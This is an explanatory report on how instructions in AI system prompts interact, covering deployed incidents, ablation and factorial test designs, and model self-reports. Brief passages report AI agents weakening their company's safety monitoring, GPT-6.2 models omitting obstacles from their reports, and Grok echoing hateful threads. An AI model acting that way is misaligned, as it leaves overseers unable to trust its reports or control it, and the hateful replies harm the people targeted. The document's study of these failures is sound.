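The first two tests need the model's token probabilities if the rates are near 0%, while the third needs only its answers. If "say when you are unsure" works inside a prompt about medical triage, a researcher could find an irrelevant passage that raises the rate of admitted doubt to the same level, then check whether the instruction works equally well with that passage. The fourth test would have to cover many tokens and layers, because Xu's results show that even the correct state at one point carries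 little of a persona's effect. It would also need the control missing from Xu's marker test, a run in which removing the instruction's contribution makes the behaviour disappear.

A reversal rules out the simple threshold account, because adding a fixed positive amount always raises the log-odds. In the experiment by An and colleagues, a user's insistence had opposite effects on Gemini 2.5 Pro under two objectives, so the objective must have changed what the insistence contributed to the log-odds.

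Gated effects are harder to classify because thresholds also exist inside the model. Some units in a layer respond only when their input exceeds a threshold. Two prompt parts could add up exactly in the residual stream and together push such a unit past its threshold, triggering a computation that neither would trigger alone. The instruction would then change the final log-odds by different amounts in the two frameworks, even though it contributed the same amount to the earlier state in both. Whether the effect counts as additive would depend on which layer the researcher measured.

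## Incidents and prompt changes in deployed products

Most of the prompts in these experiments were short ones that researchers wrote for the purpose. Companies revise much longer prompts while people are using their products, and some have published explanations when a revision went wrong. In April 2026, Anthropic said that one new line in the system prompt of its coding tool, Claude Code, had hurt quality "in combination with other prompt changes". That would be an interaction between prompt changes, but the published evidence for it is incomplete.

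### A word limit in Claude Code

Anthropic added the line because its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote more than its predecessor. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the extra text made the model smarter on hard problems but used more output tokens. Anthropic tried to shorten the output through training, changes to how the product handles the model's thinking, and the prompt. The new line told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and limited final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

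Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks, saw no regressions in the evaluations it ran, and released the line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. It was already investigating complaints about Claude Code that dated back to early March. As part of that investigation, engineers deleted lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the new line on 20 April.

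The word limits cannot explain most of the complaints, because they were live for only four days. Anthropic traced the rest to two faults that had nothing to do with the wording of the system prompt:

| Change | Live in 2026 | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
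| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because the model sometimes thought for so long that the tool appeared frozen. The bug came from an attempt to save computation when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The software should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, but it kept clearing it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. An unrelated change to how the tool displays thinking hid the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic's testers missed it.

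The three causes are hard to separate using evidence from users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an independent audit of 6,852 session files by Stella Laurenzo, who found that Claude had begun reasoning less deeply and doing less research before editing. Lower effort or deleted reasoning could produce these symptoms without any change to the prompt.

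### Was it the combination?

Anthropic's ablation compared the finished prompt with and without the word limits. To show that the harm depended on the other prompt changes, Anthropic would also need to run the same comparison on a prompt without those changes. Its account doesn't include that comparison or identify the other changes, so the drop could be additive (the same with or without the other changes) or gated (present only with them).

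The tests before release do not provide the missing comparison, even though the line passed them and then did harm in the product. Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations the second time, and a line that always lowered scores on one kind of task would pass any tests that left out that task. It is also unclear from the account whether the other prompt changes were already in place during the first tests.

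The word limits could have hurt performance without interacting with other instructions. If writing more helps the model on hard problems, as Anthropic says, then limiting what it writes between steps could make it worse in almost any prompt. The limits may also have interacted with other instructions that called for brevity. InfoQ reports a Reddit user's claim that brevity instructions remained in the system prompt after the reversal. The user quotes "short and concise" and "don't narrate deliberation", which are not the word limits, so Anthropic may have removed the limits and left other wording in place. A word limit might do more harm to a model already told not to narrate its deliberation, or it might hardly matter because the model already writes so little.

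The same user wrote a script to counteract five suspected problems and said that it improved the output. InfoQ treats this as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but it gives no measurements of the improvement, and the script, which included an instruction not to re-read files, addressed all five problems at once.

The size of the drop is also uncertain. Anthropic does not say whether 3% means percentage points or a relative fall, how many runs it made, or how many evaluations showed no drop. If the score was a success rate near 50% and the runs were independent, Anthropic would need about 2,100 runs of each version for a 3-point difference to exceed its 95% margin of error. For a 3-point interaction to do so, it would need about 4,300 runs in each of the four conditions. If Anthropic ran many evaluations, one drop of this size could also occur by chance, although finding it in two models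 makes that less likely.

Anthropic could act without settling this question, because it only had to decide whether to keep the line in its current prompt, and deleting the line from that prompt was the right test. The claim about combination matters more to other developers, who might otherwise conclude that word limits harm every coding agent, or that word limits are safe in a simpler prompt.

Anthropic has since said it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every system prompt change and continue the line-by-line ablations. It also plans to give changes that might make the model less capable a longer trial and a gradual release, and to have more staff use the same build as the public. It has added guidance that a change meant for one model should apply only to that model. It had written the word limits with Opus 4.7 in mind, but they also affected two older models.

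These checks would catch a single line that does harm in the current prompt. But like any leave-one-out ablation, they could miss two lines that each cause the same harm.

### Three lines in Grok's prompt

Ablations were also part of the explanation for an earlier and more serious failure. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, produced posts that the Grok team later apologised for. In a statement reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the team blamed an update that had unexpectedly added deprecated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours.

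According to the statement, as quoted by Willison (2025), the team ran "multiple ablations and experiments" and identified three lines as responsible. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend politically correct people. Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its response. The third told it to write engaging, human-sounding replies that did not repeat information already in the post.

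The line about tone is meant to depend on the rest of the prompt, because the thread on X determines which tone Grok should reflect. In a hateful thread, the line can therefore call for a hateful reply. According to the statement, Grok gave priority to matching earlier posts, including "unsavory" ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused. Strangers write part of the prompt, so the developer cannot know all of it in advance. A developer who tried the line only on ordinary threads could have found nothing wrong with it.

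It is unclear whether the three lines also depended on one another, because the statement mostly describes their effects as a group and gives no rates. The team could have listed the same lines if each contributed separately, if the worst posts occurred only with all three, or if any one was enough. The statement also says that the lines led Grok to ignore its "core values" in some circumstances, but it does not specify whether those values came from other instructions or from training.

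### Removing most of a prompt

Three months after the word-limit incident, Anthropic announced that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Thariq Shihipar, 2026) reports "no measurable loss" in coding tests after the change.

One reason was that instructions conflicted. In transcripts of its own staff's work, Anthropic found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the system prompt, the user's message and optional instruction files called skills had different authors. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but it needed more reasoning to resolve the contradiction.

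Anthropic had also written some rules to prevent the worst mistakes of earlier models, even though the rules were wrong for some requests. For example, earlier models often wrote incorrect comments in code, so the old prompt told Claude to "default to writing no comments" and allowed one short line at most. Anthropic accepted that this would sometimes block a useful comment. The new prompt tells Claude to write code that resembles the surrounding code and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom".

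The new rule makes Claude's behaviour depend more on context. The old rule was to write few comments everywhere, whereas the new one is to write many in a heavily commented project and few in a sparsely commented one. A test on one project is therefore less useful for predicting the instruction's effect on another. Anthropic prefers the new rule because newer models have better judgement, but evaluations now need to cover a wider variety of code.

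Cat Wu of the Claude Code team gives a similar example in an interview with the software developer Simon Willison (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*). The old prompt told Claude to always verify changes to a user interface. This made sense for most changes but not for quick text fixes. Wu points out that the model receives such an instruction every time, even if it is right only 90% of the time. The team therefore replaced the instruction with an explanation of why checking the interface matters and a request to run the app after larger changes. Wu was not fully satisfied with this version either, because small changes may need testing too.

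Anthropic also cut examples and repetition. Shihipar says examples helped models of the Opus 4 generation but restrict newer ones, which come up with better ideas than the examples contain. Anthropic had repeated some tool instructions because earlier models could overlook a single mention or pay more attention to text near the end. It now puts them only in the tool descriptions. It also moved detailed guidance on code review and verification into skills that Claude loads when needed.

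#### What "no measurable loss" means

The result does not show that every deleted instruction was useless. Some may have helped and others done harm, so removing them all left the average score unchanged. Some were duplicates, so the model still had a copy. Anthropic also rewrote some instructions and moved others to places where Claude can still find them. The result therefore compares two ways of organising guidance and does not isolate the effect of deletion.

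Detecting a problem also depends on what the evaluations cover. In April, the word limits had passed Anthropic's tests before a broader set revealed a problem. In the interview, Wu says that the team does not have "complete confidence" that a change to the prompt improves the output. The team started with tests of whether Claude completes coding tasks, and is adding tests for habits that annoy users, such as stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. A changed prompt can do as well as before on the coding tests but worse on the tests for annoying habits.

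OpenAI reports a gain from similar changes. In advice for GPT-5.6 that Willison quotes, it says leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding-agent runs and reduced tokens by 41–66%. The advice combines removing repeated instructions, removing examples and simplifying tool descriptions, so the overall results do not show which changes helped, or whether any helped only in combination with another.

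#### Instructions written for an earlier model

Anthropic still uses the full system prompt for its older models and now maintains different prompts for different models. This suggests that an instruction's value depends on the model as well as the surrounding text. A rule against comments can prevent errors in one model but stop its successor from writing useful comments. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports Shihipar's account that prompts began short, grew as models became better at understanding them, and are now shrinking again.

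Measuring this dependence would require scores for an older and a newer model, each tested with both the long and the short prompt. Anthropic has published a comparison only for newer models, and said only that the shorter prompt caused no measurable loss. Its statement that older models need the longer prompt is credible, since it has run both in a product, but outsiders cannot tell how much those models would lose or which instructions they need. Developers moving to a new model may therefore need to retest old instructions even if the prompt has not changed.

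### Instructions added as a remedy

Companies also add instructions to correct a model's faults. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the two new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. On most alignment tests, however, the new models performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra, according to system card results reported in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

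The Codex result suggests that prompting can be a remedy, but it applies only to those reporting instructions in that product. Another developer might copy them into a prompt that limits final responses to 100 words, which would leave the model less room to describe what went wrong. The word limit could then conflict with the reporting instructions, as a demand for one-word answers conflicts with a request to admit doubt. Testing the reporting instructions with and without the limit would show whether it does.

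According to an October 2026 ABC News report, OpenAI disclosed that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

### Companies as witnesses

Incident reports provide evidence about prompts that people actually use, including effects that a short laboratory prompt may never reveal. Few researchers would have thought to test Grok's tone instruction on a thread full of hate speech, or a word limit in the middle of a long coding session. These cases, like the production prompt in which Jo's car-wash instructions failed, show that an instruction's success in one setting is weak evidence that it will work in another.

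Incident reports are poor evidence of how often instructions interact, because companies investigate and explain failures that users notice. A harmful combination that lowers quality slightly may never lead to a report, and nobody has a reason to write one about a combination that works well.

The companies also have an interest in how readers understand the cause. Harm from a combination of changes sounds harder to foresee than harm from one badly chosen line, and an update that accidentally restored old instructions sounds less damaging than a decision to write them. That doesn't make either explanation false, and Anthropic was unusually frank about its own mistakes in its account. But outsiders can't check the explanations without the full prompts and the scores. Anthropic could settle most of the question about the word limits by naming the other prompt changes and publishing the results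 of all four conditions on the evaluation that showed the drop.

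## How far a prompt can be relied on, and how to test it

A test of an instruction measures its effect in one prompt, on one model and one set of tasks, and the result may not hold if any of these changes. In Jo's car-wash experiments, a ten-line prompt containing a set of reasoning steps got a perfect score, while a production prompt containing the same steps scored 0% and 30%. Anyone who relies on an instruction therefore needs evidence from the prompt that users will get. Gathering that evidence rarely requires testing every combination of the prompt's parts.

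### When separate tests are enough

Many of the effects in earlier sections were close to additive, and the best-known case is Liu's experiment with five blocks of an agent's prompt. Liu compared an additive model with one that also included every pair of blocks, using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises each extra term. The additive model scored better by 25.3, which Liu calls decisive. Most of that margin comes from the penalty. With 32 scores, the penalty is about 3.5 per term, or 35 for the ten pair terms, and the better fit offset only about 9 of it. This is a good reason not to estimate ten interactions from 32 noisy scores, but it is weaker evidence that no pair interacts, because a single real interaction would have to improve the fit enough to offset the penalty for all ten terms.

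*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) found a similar pattern outside prompting. The researchers tested five changes to how a small language model is built and trained, running 16 of the 32 combinations with two random seeds each. The largest gains mostly combined, but some smaller interactions appeared with both seeds. This took as many runs as Liu's one-seed test of all 32 combinations, and the repeats let the researchers distinguish interactions from noise.

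Some interactions also fade in stronger models. Liu's extra blocks made no measurable difference to Claude Haiku 4.5, and Qin and colleagues found that the joint effects of small groups of words were more stable in larger models. But this is not a general rule, since An and colleagues found their reversals in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max, while effects in three smaller Qwen models were closer to additive.

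Testing each instruction separately is therefore a reasonable first way to choose what to put in a prompt when a mistake would lower the average score by a few points. Separate tests are a poor basis for trusting a rule to prevent a rare, serious failure, because an additive model can fit well on average and still be wrong about the prompt in use.

### Testing one instruction

Suppose a developer wants to know whether "say when you are unsure" works in a customer-service assistant. A reasonable procedure is:

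1. Before running anything, decide how to score the behaviour and what rate would be acceptable.
2. Run the finished prompt with the instruction, without it, and with neutral text of the same length in its place.
3. Repeat with other wordings of the instruction and in at least one other position.
4. Repeat on several kinds of task, including rare ones where a failure would matter.
5. Save the exact prompt and model version with the results, and test again when the model or any line of the prompt changes.

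Comparing the instruction with neutral text tests whether the instruction's meaning matters. If a sentence about opening hours raises the rate of admitted doubt as much as the instruction does, the effect comes from length or position. This comparison works only if the rest of the prompt stays in place, which apparently wasn't the case in Liu's padding test.

Three wordings in two positions make six prompts. Neutral text in each position adds two more, and the prompt without the instruction brings the total to nine. With four tasks and 100 runs of each prompt on each task, the whole test takes 3,600 runs. The developer can then decide whether to keep the sentence. To claim that it works *because of* the framework, the developer would also need to test the instruction without the framework and a prompt with neither, as explained in an earlier section.

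The developer may not be able to see the whole prompt. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which the model's provider, the application's developer and the user each add instructions, often without seeing one another's. A test should therefore go through the same service as the product, so that it includes any hidden text. The provider can also change its layer without notice, which is a reason to repeat a small test on a schedule even if the developer has changed nothing. A hundred runs would be enough to detect a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 60%, but would not reliably detect a fall to 85%.

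### Testing ten instructions

Without a baseline, a leave-one-out test of ten instructions takes 11 prompts, while testing every combination takes 1,024. Fractional factorial designs fall between the two by testing a chosen subset of the combinations. They save effort because, as MathWorks' *Fractional Factorial Designs* explains, interactions among many factors often have no distinguishable effect. The drawback is aliasing, where one comparison measures two effects at once.

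Three instructions are enough to show the problem. Suppose that instruction A does nothing, and that B and C together raise a rate from 10% to 60% but do nothing separately. A developer tests only four of the eight prompts:

| Instructions in the prompt | Rate |
|---|---|
| A | 10% |
| B | 10% |
| C | 10% |
| A, B and C | 60% |

The two prompts with A average 35% and the two without it average 10%, so A appears to add 25 points. But in these four prompts, A is present exactly when B and C are both present or both absent, so comparing prompts with and without A is the same as measuring the interaction between B and C.

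Larger designs keep more effects apart. For ten instructions, *Tables of 2^(k-p) Fractional Factorial Designs* gives designs with these properties:

| Design | Prompts | What the developer can measure | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 11 | Each instruction's effect in the finished prompt | Its separate effect and its interactions with the other nine |
| Fraction, resolution III | 16 | A rough ranking of the instructions | Each instruction's average effect and interactions between pairs |
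| Fraction, resolution IV | 32 | Each instruction's average effect | Interactions between different pairs |
| Fraction, resolution V | 128 | Average effects and all 45 pair interactions | Pair interactions and interactions among three or more |
| Every combination | 1,024 | Everything | Nothing |

In the 16-prompt design, for example, the tenth instruction is present only when the third and fourth are both present or both absent, so its apparent effect could be the interaction between those two. The 32-prompt design avoids this problem, but after measuring ten average effects, it has only 21 comparisons left for the interactions between 45 pairs of instructions. Some interactions therefore can't be told apart, such as the one between the first and sixth instructions and the one between the second and third.

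According to *Creating clear designs*, the designs that separate all pairs are often too large to run, and they are adequate only if interactions among three or more instructions are negligible. A 64-prompt design in the same tables is a useful compromise because it keeps 33 of the 45 pairs separate from every other pair. Developers can number the instructions so that those 33 include the pairs they most suspect of interacting.

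#### Averages and the finished prompt

A fractional design is efficient because every prompt contributes to every estimate. With 3,200 runs in total and rates near 50%, the 32-prompt design measures each instruction's average effect to within about 3.5 points, while leave-one-out measures the effect of removing each one to within about 8 points. But the fractional design averages over prompts that mostly lack about half the instructions, whereas leave-one-out measures effects in the prompt that users will get.

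This matters most when many instructions work together. Suppose a 50-point gain occurs only when all ten are present. At most one of the 32 prompts contains all ten, so each instruction would appear to add about 3 points, which is within the margin of error. Deleting any one instruction from the full prompt would remove the whole gain and reveal the dependence. A developer who uses a fractional design should therefore also run the finished prompt many times and compare the result with the additive prediction.

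Because long prompts can make a model reason less well, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, design experiments in which every prompt contains the same small number of parts. They aim to use each part equally often and each pair of parts equally often. With ten parts and four per prompt, 15 prompts can include each part six times and each pair twice. They applied the approach to prompt parts for school mathematics problems, using Llama-3.1-8B.

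This suits a developer who is choosing a few parts from a long list. It suits a finished prompt less well, because no test prompt contains all ten parts. Adding one part also means leaving out another, so the scores can be used to rank the parts but not to tell whether including any of them is better than including none.

#### Following up suspect pairs

A pair of instructions deserves a full four-condition test if the results of these tests point to it, or if one instruction refers to the other, repeats it or competes with it. Leave-one-out already covers three of the conditions: the full prompt, the prompt without the first instruction and the prompt without the second. Each suspect pair therefore needs only one more prompt, with both instructions removed. The four-condition test would also catch the equally harmful pairs that leave-one-out misses.

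Testing all 45 pairs this way would take 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 prompts, fewer than 128, and every result would apply to the finished prompt. But with 12,800 runs in total, the margin of error on an interaction would be about 13 points, compared with 3.5 for the 128-prompt design. It is usually better to pick a few pairs in advance and run them many more times. The four-condition test should also use new runs, because a pair may have looked suspicious in a noisy first test by chance.

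### What a clean result guarantees

For a rule against something harmful, the developer mainly wants to know how often the finished prompt fails. Suppose the assistant must never reveal another customer's address, and it reveals none in 300 independent runs. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, zero failures in *n* runs give a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and urges surgeons to use it before they call a technique safe.

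A limit of 1% may still be far too high, since a product with 100,000 conversations a day could have up to 1,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. A single failure in 300 runs would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use, so repeating a few questions is not enough. Even a random sample can miss rare situations. If the assistant fails every time a user pastes in a hostile conversation, and this happens in 0.5% of sessions, a random sample of 300 sessions would miss every such case 22% of the time. An instruction like Grok's to match the tone of a thread could pass a test this way. Each situation where a failure would be serious needs its own 300 runs.

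The selection problem described earlier also applies here. If a developer tries 20 versions of a prompt that all fail 1% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes a 300-run test. The chosen version therefore needs to be tested again on a new set of runs.

Even a properly conducted test covers only the prompt, model and kinds of input that the developer used. If someone then adds a line about being concise, the test no longer establishes the limit of 1%, or even a looser one such as 5%. The old result is only a reason to hope that the new rate is similar.

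### Asking the model which instruction matters

Asking the model which part of its prompt affects it most would take much less work. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested whether models can answer such questions about their own behaviour. In one task, another model divided a prompt into three parts. The researchers removed each part in turn, recorded how often the answer changed, and then asked the model under test which removal would matter most.

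Six leading models averaged 0.812 out of 1 on this task, but this score is inflated because ties counted as correct. By default, the researchers drew only one answer from each version of the prompt. If no removal changed the answer, all three parts tied and the model was marked correct whichever one it named. The researchers therefore also compared models with a simple rule, such as always giving the most common answer. Across nine kinds of question, the best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, beat the rule by an average of 0.147. Llama-3.1-8B did no better than the rule.

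Claude Opus 4.7 gave a plausible but wrong explanation of which part of one prompt mattered most. The prompt asked how many hours two people would need to finish a jigsaw puzzle, and told the model to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. The model gave the correct answer, 1 hour, in all five runs. Removing the request for hours changed all five answers, mostly to 60, the number of minutes, while removing the instruction to give a smaller number changed none. Yet the model named that instruction as the most important, predicting that it would push the answer below 1.

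In the same example, when the prompt no longer asked for hours, one of the five answers was 30, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the instruction to give a smaller number. That instruction did nothing in the full prompt but may have had some effect in the shorter one, although a single answer is very weak evidence.

Models also misjudged how additions to a prompt would affect their answers. In another arithmetic problem, the researchers added a note with a wrong value for one person's weight. GPT-5.5 changed its answer in 9 of 10 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10, but both predicted that they would ignore the note.

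If models had special access to the causes of their own behaviour, they should predict it better than other models can, but Zeng and colleagues found no consistent advantage. After training on such prediction questions, a Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model could. A model's account of its own prompt is therefore more like an informed reader's guess than a measurement.

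Asking the model cannot replace ablation. It can suggest which instructions to test first, and the researchers' early work on prompt engineering found some small, uneven benefits from doing this. They warn that an unreliable self-report can be worse than none. Their question concerns the removal of one part at a time, so even a perfect answer would only reproduce a leave-one-out test. To find interactions, a developer would have to ask about pairs, and the study does not show that models can answer such questions.

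### Prompts as instruments of governance

Regulators have begun to treat system prompts as evidence of how a product behaves. Neumann and colleagues compared this approach with the research. They started from 923 records published between 2022 and 2025, kept 287 papers, and sorted the papers' claims about system-level instructions into eight goals. Six concern the system: alignment, accessibility, adaptability, performance, stability and security. The other two concern how people write and audit prompts.

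Neumann and colleagues found both supporting and critical claims for every goal. On stability, for example, some papers report that an explicit order of priority keeps behaviour consistent. Others report that models sometimes follow lower-priority instructions more reliably than higher-priority ones, or that results change with the order of instructions and over long conversations. Some papers find personas useful for adapting a model, while others find their effects small or close to random.

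The review lists claims without evaluating the experiments behind them, so it can't show which side is right about a given goal. Both sides may be right about the prompts they tested. If an instruction's effect depends on its framework, model and task, studies that differ in all three will get different results even when each is sound. Much of the research also predates current models.

The two policies the review examines in detail rely on the prompt's text to different degrees. A US executive order of July 2025 on government purchases of language models lets vendors show that a model is ideologically neutral by disclosing its system prompt, among other documents. Later guidance mentions system prompts in connection with training, company controls and changes by third parties, but not in its section on evaluating models. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from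 July 2025, goes further by giving evaluation teams the system prompt, but it does not require a record of prompt versions or a new evaluation when the prompt changes.

Neumann and colleagues warn that such policies can create a "false sense of control". Disclosure does let outsiders spot a missing rule or a contradiction and repeat a test on the same text. But it can't show how often the model follows a rule, and that rate could differ for the same sentence in two vendors' prompts. The review recommends pairing the text with evaluations, documenting changes, testing how the layers of the prompt stack work together, and setting thresholds that a prompt must meet before release. It also warns that prompts are so easy to edit that they can become the default remedy where something else would be more robust.

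### When wording is not enough

When even a rare failure is unacceptable and ordinary software can prevent it, software should enforce the requirement, so that it doesn't depend on the model following the prompt. For example, a prompt can tell a customer-service assistant never to refund more than £100, but if the refund tool rejects larger amounts, the limit holds whatever else the prompt contains and however a user phrases the request. Similarly, an assistant that only needs to read a database can use a read-only account. The prompt can still mention these limits so that the assistant doesn't waste time on requests that will fail.

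Checks in code also suit requirements about form. A program can count words, confirm that an answer contains the required fields, or block a message that includes a card number. These checks can have bugs and need their own tests, but adding a sentence about tone to the prompt will not change what they do. The model must not be able to edit them, or they will again depend on its behaviour.

The case for moving a rule out of the prompt is stronger when strangers supply part of the text, as on a social network or when an assistant reads incoming email, because the developer cannot test the rule in every context. It is also stronger when the prompt changes every week, because the developer must retest the rule after each change.

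Code and permission settings can't replace many useful instructions, such as those to admit doubt at the right moment, match a project's style or explain a decision kindly. For these, the developer has to rely on wording and measure how often it works. If it fails too often, the developer can only narrow what the product does, for instance by having the assistant pass medical questions to a person instead of answering them with a caveat.
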